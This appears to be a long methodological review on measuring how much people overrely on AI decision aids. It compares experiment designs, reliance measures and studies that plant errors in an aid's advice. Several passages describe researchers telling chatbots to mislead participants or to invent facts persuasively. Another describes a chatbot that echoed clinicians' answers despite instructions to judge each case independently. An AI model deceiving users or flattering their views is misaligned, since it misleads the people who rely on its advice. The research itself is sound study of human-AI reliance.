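|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, error-trial rate, accuracy | yes | yes | yes |
| Errors added by wrong advice | yes | no | yes, on average |
| Switch rate, RAIR and RSR | yes | no | estimate for the group |
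| Weight of advice | yes | no | estimate for the group |
| Which people changed their answer | yes | no | no |

The group estimates rearrange the earlier equation linking agreement to switching, which assumes that nobody abandons an answer the aid confirms. The unaided group's answers take the place of initial ones:

estimated switch rate = (match with advice − match without) ÷ (1 − match without)

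Suppose one group of people like Ana gets advice and another doesn't. When the aid is right, 90% of the aided group and 80% of the unaided group give its answer, so the estimate is 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50%, which is Ana's RAIR. When the aid is wrong, 60% and 20% give its answer, so the estimate is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 50%. Ana's RSR is one minus this, also 50%. The same calculation for people like Ben gives a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 80%. All four figures match those calculated from Ana's and Ben's initial answers.

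A similar comparison works for numerical estimates. If unaided people estimate 200 on average, everyone in the other group gets advice of 300, and that group averages 240, the average weight of advice is 0.4. But this assumes that people give the same weight to advice whether it is close to or far from what they would have estimated alone, which they usually don't.

### An average effect doesn't show who was swayed

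Suppose an aid gives wrong advice on a question. Of 100 people who see the advice, 50 answer wrongly, compared with 30 of 100 who don't see it. If the groups are otherwise alike, the advice added 20 wrong answers. It may have misled 20 people and helped nobody, or misled 35 and prompted 15 others to look again and find the right answer. It could have misled all 50, if the 30 who would have been wrong without it all answered correctly. The formula above rules out the last two cases only by assumption.

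Researchers also can't tell which of the 50 wrong answers the advice caused, because nobody answers the same question both with and without it. Comparing novices with experts gives only an average for each group. A hospital that wants to know which of its doctors overrely on advice needs either the answers they gave before seeing the advice or many unaided cases from each doctor.

A sequential design does record who changed their answer, although some of those people would have changed it without advice.

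### How a first answer can change the second

Asking for an initial answer makes people think before they see the advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) classifies this as one of the cognitive forcing designs mentioned earlier and reports that it has reduced overreliance on wrong recommendations. The procedure used to measure overreliance can therefore reduce it, so a sequential experiment may find less overreliance than the same aid would cause in ordinary use.

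*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) instead argues that showing the advice together with the question gives people less reason to engage, which can artificially raise overreliance. Both papers expect lower overreliance when people answer first. Which estimate is more realistic depends on whether people using the real aid would think about the problem before consulting it.

Answering first might also make people stick to their own opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested whether people use advice better if they can't form an opinion beforehand. In the first study, 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. Half gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final one. The rest saw six people's estimates for a food identified only by a letter, such as "D", so they had no opinion of their own.

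In the second study, nobody gave an initial estimate, but half of the students still knew which food it was. The third study was similar, except that students who hadn't known the food learned its name after answering and could then revise their answers. The table shows the average error in calories.

| | Knew the food | Did not know the food |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (those who knew the food estimated first) | 76.2 | 66.0 |
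| Study 2 (no initial estimate) | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Study 3 (no initial estimate) | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 after learning the name |

Students who knew the food did worse in every study. In the first, they kept their initial estimate 52.5% of the time, although averaging all six estimates would have reduced their error to 55.2. The second study did not ask for an initial estimate, and their error hardly changed, which suggests that stating an estimate had not tied them to it. However, comparing two separate experiments could miss a modest effect.

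Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that commitment explains the result, because the students answered neutral questions in private and earned money for accuracy. They suggest that people give their own opinion more weight because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for other people's. If so, people in a concurrent design also form an opinion and favour it, but the researcher can't see what that opinion was.

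The students' own knowledge added little to the advice of five or six equally informed people. An expert with a less accurate adviser would lose much more by ignoring their own knowledge, so the studies don't show that doctors should read the AI's diagnosis before looking at the patient.

### Expecting advice

Participants in sequential experiments usually know that advice is coming, so they may give a rough first answer and save their effort for the second. They would then have less reason to defend the first answer and might move further towards the advice.

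Psychologists at the University of Tübingen tested the effect of expecting advice in five experiments with about 2,000 people, who estimated quantities such as a product's carbon footprint or the number of objects in a picture. In three of the experiments, people gave all their initial estimates before receiving any advice. In two of these three, people who had expected advice gave it 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points less weight than people who had not, and in the third they gave it 0.2 points more. None of these differences was statistically significant.

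In the other two experiments, advice followed each estimate directly, as it does in most studies of AI advice. Before each question, people read that they had either an 80% or a 20% chance of receiving advice. They gave advice more weight when they had been told the chance was 80%, by 4.6 percentage points in one experiment and 2.3 in the other, and both differences were significant. The larger difference would raise a weight of 0.39 to about 0.44, so expecting advice can explain only a small part of the reliance found in sequential experiments.

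The experiments provide little evidence that expecting advice made people's first answers less careful. Initial estimates did not differ consistently between people who expected advice and those who didn't, and in one experiment the estimates were less extreme and varied less when people expected advice. People who expected advice also expected a chance to revise, so the experiments can't separate the effects of these two expectations. Researchers can give people a reason to take the first answer seriously by paying them for both answers, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* did.

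### Comparing the two orders directly

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and rate each of three defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave its own assessment, which contradicted the statements in the last case. One group judged each case and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment. The other group confirmed or modified the assessment first, then gave their own judgment after it had been removed from the screen.

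| Right answers in the last case | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 66.2% (before seeing the AI's assessment) | 34.2% (assessment on screen) |
| Step 2 | 43.2% (assessment on screen) | 36.8% (assessment no longer shown) |

Agudo and colleagues emphasise the highly significant difference between people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment (66.2%) and people who had (36.8%). This shows that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't show that answering first protects against it. Once both groups had seen the assessment, the figures were 43.2% for those who judged first and 34.2% for the others, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.26). A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% interval from 7 points worse to 25 points better for those who judged first, so a useful benefit remains possible.

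Only 25 people agreed with the AI's wrong assessment, 10 who had judged first and 15 who had not. Most of the others who answered wrongly in that step chose "medium". An agreement rate would not count them as following the AI, although many had probably moved towards its assessment.

A more recent trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), gave 70 US clinicians up to six written cases and a customised GPT-4 chatbot. Some used the chatbot from the start, while others answered first and then pasted their answers into the chat. Clinicians who used it from the start scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after using it. The difference between the groups' final scores was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). However, clinicians who used the chatbot from the start scored 8.9 points higher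 on final diagnoses and next steps (p = 0.026).

Researchers could see how the AI changed individual decisions only in the group that also answered before seeing its advice. That group's scores for final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The other group presumably had such losses too, but its single set of answers isn't enough to identify them.

The order also seems to have changed the AI's advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's suggestions included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently, but it sometimes followed the clinician. Researchers running a sequential test of a chatbot should therefore keep the user's initial answer out of the chat, or they may measure agreement with advice that partly repeats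 the user's opinion.

### Inferring hidden switches

In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) developed a way to estimate how often people switch in a concurrent design. Sixty online workers sorted 256 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, truck or oven. Each worker had an AI's help with 192 pictures, randomly chosen for each worker, and none with the other 64. Each picture therefore had answers from people who saw the AI's suggestion (typically 45) and from people who didn't (typically 15).

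The model uses the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty. From these it calculates θ, the probability that a given person would get a given picture right alone:

ln[θ ÷ (1 − θ)] = *s* × ability − difficulty

Here *s* describes how sharply the picture separates able people from less able ones. The model then assumes that people keep their own answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability α. When the AI is right:

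P(final answer right) = θ + (1 − θ) × α

If someone would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% with the AI, α is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 50%. This is the earlier formula for group averages, but in this model α can vary with the person, the AI's accuracy and confidence, and the person's own confidence. On trials with advice, people rated their confidence only after seeing it, so the model estimates what their confidence would have been without the AI from the link between accuracy and confidence on unaided trials.

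By these estimates, people switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when they worked with a more accurate AI. To check the method, Tejeda and colleagues ran a sequential experiment with 75 other workers and counted their switches directly. The pattern was the same, although some of the rates differed. Final accuracy was similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% with the three AIs in the concurrent experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the sequential one. Each experiment had 20 to 25 people per AI, so this is only modest evidence that the order makes no difference.

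The model assumes that people of equal skill give similar answers to the same picture. It also assumes that someone who would be wrong alone is equally likely to choose any of the 15 wrong categories, which is doubtful because people mistake a cat for a dog more often than for a truck. Suppose that, without advice, people identify a blurry cat correctly 60% of the time and call it a dog 20% of the time, and that the AI's answer is also "dog". Under the model's assumptions, only 40% ÷ 15, or 2.7%, of unaided people would answer "dog". If everyone ignored the AI, 20% would still give the same answer as the AI, and the switch rate estimated from that picture alone would be (0.20 − 0.027) ÷ (1 − 0.027), or about 18%, instead of zero. Researchers could avoid this error by using the unaided answers to estimate how often people make each mistake, though they would need more than 15 answers per picture.

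The model also assumes that everyone forms an answer independently of the AI. Someone who sees the AI's answer, "dog", before looking closely at the picture may never form their own. In that case, α still describes how much the advice changed people's answers, but not how often they overruled their own judgment.

### Laboratory and workplace

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers call the sequential design "somewhat artificial" because an assistant is meant to save people work, and answering everything twice adds to it. Many workplaces show the advice from the start. Prison officials in Catalonia, for example, see the RisCanvi system's estimate of an inmate's risk of reoffending and then confirm or modify it. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that the officials disagree with the estimate only 3.2%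 of the time. Without independent assessments, nobody can tell how much of that agreement comes from relying on the system.

Other workplaces could ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) assigned 19 radiologists to see an AI's findings either together with the X-ray or after making a provisional diagnosis, and a company was considering both arrangements for actual use. A sequential experiment is the realistic design for studying the second arrangement.

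People may also form an answer before the advice arrives, even if nobody asks them to. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants had to decide before a countdown ended whether a patient needed treatment such as a blood transfusion, and a recommendation appeared partway through. When the recommendation was wrong, 34 of the 70 answers (49%) were also wrong. In 26 of those 34 cases, the participant had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. In the other eight, the participant either switched to a wrong answer afterwards (two cases) or gave a first answer afterwards (six cases). The advice could therefore have prompted at most eight of the errors, although it may have discouraged some participants in the other 26 cases from reconsidering. Recording when people answer can thus reveal some initial answers without asking for them.

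A concurrent design with an unaided group seems better for estimating how much harm an aid would do where people see its advice from the start, since it leaves the normal way of working intact. A sequential design is better for finding out who changes a right answer and under what conditions. Researchers able to run a larger experiment could randomly assign people to unaided, concurrent and sequential groups. Comparing final answers in the sequential and concurrent groups would show whether asking for a first answer had changed the result.

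## Planting errors in the aid's advice

Researchers can observe people following wrong advice only when the aid makes a mistake. Good aids make few mistakes, so experimenters often add some.

### Why natural errors are too few

An aid that is right 95% of the time errs about once in 20 trials. If each participant does 20 trials, about 36% of participants will never see an error, and most of the rest will see only one or two. Showing one participant 20 errors would take about 400 trials. Even then, a participant who follows 12 of the 20 errors has a measured overreliance rate of 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%, so the researcher couldn't tell whether this person follows most of the aid's errors or fewer than half.

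Pooling results across participants gives a better average. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, 200 people doing 20 trials each would together see about 200 errors. But if everyone sees the same 20 cases, those errors may all be the same wrong recommendation, and far more or far fewer people might have followed a different one.

Estimates can be imprecise even when natural errors are frequent. Cusacovich and colleagues observed 51 natural errors with the AI's suggestions visible, but the doctors' error-trial rate of 57% still had an interval from 43% to 70%.

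If the aid never errs, overreliance looks the same as justified reliance, because people who copy every answer score the same as people who check every answer. If the experimenter makes the aid wrong on six of 20 trials, each participant has six trials that can reveal overreliance. But the number, timing and type of planted errors all affect how often people follow the wrong advice.

### The number of errors

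People seem to miss more of an aid's errors when the errors are rare. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to look for a T among similar shapes in 120 cloudy images. A simulated algorithm drew a box around any shape it had supposedly identified as a T. In one experiment its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%, and at 95% it was wrong on only six images. Participants were less likely to notice its errors when it was very accurate, although even a poor algorithm made the task easier when it was right.

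This fits a well-established finding that people often miss rare targets of any kind. An experimenter who plants many errors therefore gets more data, but participants will probably follow a smaller share of them.

Seeing more errors also makes people less willing to use an aid. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and failed on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

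Someone who cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their bids also reflect doubts about their own skill.

### The first error

People can respond very differently to an aid's first error than to later ones. In the life-support experiment by Bahner and colleagues, some students had only heard that the aid might fail. Of these, 80% overlooked the first fault the aid missed, but only 22% overlooked the second. Averaging the two results would give about 50% and hide this difference. The groups had only about a dozen students each, but the drop is large.

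Reichenbach and colleagues also varied how many correct diagnoses the aid gave before the critical error. Six of 44 students followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after 20, although the researchers had expected the longer run to make students more careless. Whether students had already seen a false diagnosis mattered more, as described earlier. But with only 11 student errors in total, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the longer run.

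A design built around one late error is expensive. Each of the 88 students attended on three days, earned €70, and provided one critical observation. The researchers also told everyone to expect five blocks of work so that students couldn't anticipate the end of the session, which came after one or four.

### Plausibility and difficulty

Planted errors can fool many more people when they are plausible or concern an unfamiliar subject than when they are absurd. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues had psychology students answer 30 two-option reasoning questions. The students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the last discussion, the chatbot always disagreed with the student.

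In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about. Without feedback, about 89% of students switched to the chatbot's answer, at about the same rate whether it was right or wrong. In the third experiment, the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, between 38% and 48% gave up their right answer after the conversation. The choice of question seems to have cut the rate by about half, though the comparison is rough because the experiments took place at different times.

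In the third experiment, 42% of students who talked with the chatbot switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating it. Studies that plant wrong answers without arguments for them may therefore underestimate how misleading a chatbot can be. But the researchers had instructed this chatbot to persuade students as effectively as possible and allowed it to invent facts. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake may give a weaker argument, or correct itself when the user objects.

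Trials with planted errors can also be easier or harder than trials with correct advice. Matzen and colleagues built matched sets of images, with targets and distractors of the same shade in the same places, so that the algorithm's errors did not fall on harder images. This allows a fair comparison between right and wrong advice. But real aids tend to make errors on cases that people also find hard, so people may catch matched errors more easily than natural ones.

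The mix of errors also matters. Participants did much worse when the algorithm failed to mark a T than when it marked the wrong shape, so a study could raise participants' error rate just by planting more misses.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, but the average bids, 23 and 25 cents respectively, did not differ significantly.

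### Feedback and warnings

Participants who are told the right answer after each trial learn something about the aid from every planted error. Jones and colleagues varied both the feedback and the chatbot's record on the first four questions. The table shows how many students switched to the chatbot's answer on the last question.

| Last question | Chatbot's earlier answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
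|---|---|---|---|
| Student felt unsure | all right | 95% | 90% |
| | half right | 80% | 88% |
| | all wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student was confidently right | all right | 67% | 38% |
| | all wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students took the chatbot's past accuracy into account only when they received feedback. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not significantly change how many students followed the next one.

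However, feedback could make people more vulnerable to the rare errors of an aid that is usually right. Among students who had been confident in a correct answer, 67% followed the chatbot's error after feedback confirmed its four earlier answers, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback.

Most experimenters also tell participants that the aid can be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were told this later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who were not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24% and 21%).

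Vague warnings often have little effect on decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them detect its errors. An experimenter who tells participants which cases to distrust may therefore measure much less overreliance than one who gives a general warning.

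### Invented errors, real errors and hidden operators

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 15 used real AI models and seven used simulated ones. Simulation lets researchers choose which advice is wrong. Matzen and colleagues point out that the cases a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right. But Raees and Papangelis worry that simulated systems can't fully reproduce how real AI and its users behave. For example, an invented error may lack the odd wording that would make a user suspicious of a real one.

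Researchers can instead collect a real model's errors and show people more of them than they would normally see. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues replayed real answers from the model Step 3.5 Flash, using film questions that it nearly always got wrong. Every participant saw the same answers, word for word.

Another way to find real errors is to select cases on which the model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 low-confidence items, and the model had got 76 of them wrong. This method is efficient, but it leaves out the errors a model makes with high confidence, which people may find hardest to catch.

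One form of AI help in that study raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items the model got right. On items it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not significant. The paper treats this difference as evidence of overreliance, but as in other comparisons of right and wrong advice, the difference mainly reflects the benefit of good advice.

A person can also pose as the system and type its replies from another room, a method known as the Wizard of Oz. The hidden operator can respond to anything a participant asks and make mistakes at planned moments. But operators are slow, may unintentionally treat participants differently, and may be less convincing than a real chatbot. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, students followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The difference could come from how the chatbots argued or from what students believed about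 their advisers.

### A chatbot that gives wrong answers on purpose

Researchers can now get much of the operator's flexibility by giving a chatbot hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with GPT-4o in three experiments on 1,372 people. Participants attempted seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

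Participants could ask the chatbot for help whenever they liked. For each puzzle, it randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, a third of the 359 participants had no chatbot.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

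People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people were already tempted to give. Even someone who works out "10 cents" alone and then asks the chatbot to confirm it counts as having surrendered. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Access to a chatbot set to be wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, including those where people didn't consult it. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8% of puzzles where people did consult it, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). Roughly two-thirds of the people who followed a wrong answer might therefore have got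 the puzzle wrong anyway.

People with the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. They also got slightly more answers right overall (about 51% against 46%).

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. In the third, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. All participants did one puzzle without the chatbot as a baseline.

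| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 80% | 58% |
| Right answers without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy lost | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduced surrender. People who received them followed fewer wrong answers, but they also solved many more puzzles on their own, so fewer of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. The accuracy they lost when the chatbot was wrong did not shrink. It appeared to rise from 12 to 19 points, though this could easily be due to chance because the baseline uses only one puzzle per person. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, since participants received both or neither.

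### From 30% errors to 2%

The mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, used wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images, or 30%. A hospital whose aid errs 2% of the time might want to know what the inexperienced readers' accuracy, 79.7% with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones, implies for its own staff. With *e* for the aid's error rate:

expected accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with right advice + *e* × accuracy with wrong advice

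This gives 61.7% for an aid that errs 30% of the time and 78.5% for one that errs 2%. The calculation changes the mix of trials but assumes that readers treat each kind of advice as they did in the experiment.

People probably won't check an aid's advice as carefully at work as they do in an experiment where planted errors are common. Matzen and colleagues found that people notice fewer errors when errors are rare. Checking also saves less time. Suppose a check takes one minute and always catches an error that would otherwise take ten minutes to fix. If the aid errs 30% of the time in the experiment, each check saves three minutes on average. If it errs 2% of the time at work, each check saves only 12 seconds, so someone who cares only about time would check everything in the experiment and nothing at work.

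Overall accuracy can hide this change. If readers' accuracy with wrong suggestions fell from 19.8% to 10%, their expected accuracy with the 2% aid would drop only from 78.5% to 78.3%. But they would be right on only half as many of the cases where the aid is wrong, and catching those errors may be the hospital's main reason for keeping them involved. If greater trust also raised their accuracy with right suggestions to 90%, overall accuracy would rise to about 88%.

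Reweighting can still be useful for rough estimates. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot would have improved average accuracy as long as the chatbot was wrong on fewer than about 64% of puzzles. This again assumes that people would behave the same way at any error rate, but people who knew that a chatbot was wrong that often would presumably stop asking it.

The assumption that people follow each error equally often, however common errors are, is safest when they cannot learn how often the aid errs. Students in the study by Jones and colleagues got no feedback, and they followed the chatbot about equally often whether its earlier answers had been right or wrong. Participants in the study by Matzen and colleagues also got no feedback, but they could spot errors by looking at the images. To test the assumption, researchers can plant errors at several rates, such as 30%,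 10% and 5%, and see whether people follow each error more often as errors become rarer.

### Planted tests at work

Many airports already test their security screeners in a similar way. Software occasionally adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then displays a message that it was a test. Real bombs are so rare that airports could hardly measure how well screeners detect them without these tests. This method, called threat image projection, measures how well people find threats, not how much they rely on an aid.

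A reliance drill would apply the same idea to advice. For example, a hospital could put an old X-ray with a known diagnosis into a radiologist's queue, along with a deliberately wrong AI reading. The software would reveal the test as soon as the radiologist gave a diagnosis, so the answer would not affect any patient's treatment.

Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day with an aid that errs on 2% of them. The radiologist meets about one natural error a day and may never find out about it. Planting one error per 100 scans would raise the error rate to about 3% and give researchers about ten planted errors to study in a month of 20 working days.

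Each drill also gives feedback, so it changes the behaviour it measures. The first drill gives the best estimate of how a radiologist normally works, while later ones show how they work when they expect to be tested. This change could make patients safer, as long as the radiologist doesn't simply learn to recognise old X-rays.

### Deception and debriefing

Planted errors work only if participants don't know which advice is wrong. Jones and colleagues told students in the consent form that some deception was necessary and promised a full explanation afterwards. At the end, they told students that their adviser was a chatbot instructed to argue for particular answers, and gave them the right answer to every question they had seen.

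That list of correct answers was important because, without it, many students would have left more certain of something false. In the first experiment, students' average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Mentioning deception in advance can also affect the results, because suspicious participants may reject advice they would normally accept. In the same experiment, students whose chatbot had given four wrong answers thought it about as likely that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9 on a seven-point scale) as that it had made mistakes (5.7). If they were reacting to a suspected trick, their behaviour may not show how people respond to ordinary errors. Before explaining the experiment, researchers can check for this by asking participants what they suspected.

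Consent is harder to obtain at work, where employees may not feel free to refuse. An employer can tell staff that drills with planted errors take place without saying when, and can keep real patients or customers out of them. Using the results to judge individuals would be unpopular, and it would be unfair because a few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's overreliance. For example, a radiologist who follows six of ten planted errors has a measured rate of 60%, with a 95% interval from about 31% to 83%.

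## Why measures taken from the same data disagree

Ana and Ben each completed 100 trials with an aid that was right on 80 of them. These are their results on the main measures:

| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 76% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 52% |
| Aid errors followed | 60% | 60% |
| Errors added by wrong advice | 40 points | 10 points |
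| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 50% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 50% | 80% |
| Reliance loss, if image quality gives clues | 0 points | 12.6 points |
| Discrimination loss, if image quality gives clues | 8 points | 1.4 points |

Which of them overrelies more depends on what the word means:

- If it means ending up with the aid's wrong answer, they are equal, at 12 errors out of 20 each.
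- If it means giving up a right answer for a wrong one, Ana overrelies more, with eight such trials to Ben's two.
- If it means following the aid more often than it is right, Ana overrelies slightly (84% against 80%) and Ben underrelies (76%).
- If it means switching more often than an ideal decision-maker would, neither overrelies, and Ben underrelies.
- If it means doing worse with the aid than without it, neither overrelies. Ana's accuracy stays the same and Ben's rises by 22 points.
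- If it means accepting advice without checking it, their answers can't settle the question.

Ana therefore overrelies more than Ben in two of these senses, and he overrelies more than her in none. Ben has a slightly higher switch rate and a higher score on the influence index of Campagner and colleagues, but both figures measure how much the advice influenced him, and it mostly led him to right answers.

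### Different denominators

The percentage for giving up right answers depends on what a researcher divides Ana's eight trials and Ben's two by:

| Right answers given up, as a share of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 8% | 2% |
| Trials with initial disagreement | 25% | 4% |
| Switches to the aid's answer | 50% | 8% |
| Trials where the aid was wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Trials where the aid was wrong and the person first right | 50% | 20% |

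Ana's figure is always higher, but the ratio between the two ranges from 2.5 to 6.5.

Published overreliance rates differ in the same way. Srinivasan and Thomason count only trials where the person first disagreed with the AI's wrong answer, which would give Ana 50% and Ben 20%. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) counts every trial where the person's answer matched flawed advice, which would give both Ana and Ben 60%.

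The AI in those experiments recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Accepting the inferior medicine counted as overreliance, but it also earned half a point for accuracy.

Researchers also use the same name for different measures. Mishra and colleagues define "appropriate reliance" as the share of final decisions that are right, so Ana would get 80%. Campagner and colleagues use the name for a score that also depends on confidence ratings.

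### Different baselines

Ana and Ben both follow 60% of the aid's errors, 10 points more than a coin flip would match. Compared with how often their own initial answers matched those errors, Ana's rate is 40 points higher and Ben's is 10 points higher.

Hidden advice can also supply the baseline. In Cusacovich and colleagues' *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes*, participants chose a card after a "teacher" had chosen one, but could only sometimes see the teacher's choice. They matched it more often when they could see it.

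In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used the alien puzzles again. They concede that their overreliance rate counts answers that would have matched the AI's anyway, but argue that this raises everyone's rate by the same amount, so comparisons between people remain valid. The increase would differ for Ana and Ben, who would have matched 20% and 50% of the aid's errors without advice. The argument is more convincing for the puzzles, because they had several possible answers, but only where the AI recommended a random wrong one. Where it recommended a correct but inferior medicine, a weak participant could easily have chosen the same one alone.

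### Skill, the aid's accuracy and shared errors

Suppose that when advice contradicts Ben, he always takes 60% of it when it is right and 20% when it is wrong, so his RAIR and RSR never change. The table changes one other feature of the example at a time. In the last column, Ben's initial accuracy is still 50%, but his initial answers share 16 of the aid's 20 errors instead of 10.

| | Original | Ben is first right on 80% of trials | Aid is right on 60% of trials | Ben shares 16 of the aid's errors |
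|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 76% | 81% | 72% | 83% |
| Switch rate | 52% | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| Aid errors followed | 60% | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| Errors added by wrong advice | 10 points | 16 points | 10 points | 4 points |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 86% | 64% | 70% |

When Ben becomes more skilled, he follows fewer of the aid's errors because he makes fewer of the same mistakes himself. But the advice adds more errors than before because he starts with more right answers that it can lead him to change. His switch rate falls because the aid is now right in only half of their disagreements, down from 80%.

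A less accurate aid lowers Ben's agreement and switch rates because it gives him fewer correct recommendations to accept. But he now follows it on 72% of trials, while it is right on only 60%. If overreliance means following advice more often than it is right, he has gone from underreliance to overreliance, even though he treats advice the same way as before.

When Ben and the aid make more of the same errors, Ben looks much worse on the trials where the aid is wrong (84% against 60%), although the advice does less damage than before.

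Conversely, people can treat advice very differently while the simpler rates hardly move. After the tutorial in He and colleagues' experiment, participants who had underestimated themselves had almost the same agreement and switch rates as before, but their RAIR fell from 68% to 45% and their RSR from 72% to 30%. They followed less correct advice and more wrong advice, and the two changes cancelled out in the switch rate. Part of both falls is probably regression to the mean, as with their accuracy.

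Accuracy can hide a difference in the same way. Among participants under time pressure in the second alien experiment, those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start worked faster and followed flawed advice more often than those who answered before seeing it. The two groups were about equally accurate. If their accuracy really was equal, the first group must have made up for the flawed advice elsewhere, presumably by accepting more of the good advice.

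### Outcomes and expected payoffs

Changing the stakes can change who overrelies without changing any score based on outcomes. In the version of the example with clear and blurry images, both kinds of error are equally serious, so Ana should switch in 50% of her disagreements with the aid and Ben in 80% of his.

Now suppose that following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. On clear images, the aid is right in 12 of its 16 disagreements with Ana. If she always kept her own answer in those cases, she would make 12 of the less harmful errors. If she always switched, she would make four of the more harmful errors, which do as much harm as 20 of the less harmful ones. She should keep her answer even on clear images, so her switch rate of 50% is far too high.

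Ben should still switch on clear images, because the aid is right in 38 of its 40 disagreements with him there. His ideal rate stays at 80% and he still underrelies. RAIR, RSR and the share of aid errors followed are unchanged for both of them.

### Pooling trials or averaging people

Pooling everyone's trials can give a different rate from averaging each person's, as it did for switch rates. The choice can even reverse a comparison. Suppose two people use display A, two others use display B, and the researcher counts how often they follow wrong advice:

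| | One user | Other user | Average of the two rates | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 30% | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Display B | 0 of 2 (0%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20% | 8 of 22 (36%) |

Display A looks worse if we average and better if we pool, because the people with 20 trials dominate the pooled rates.

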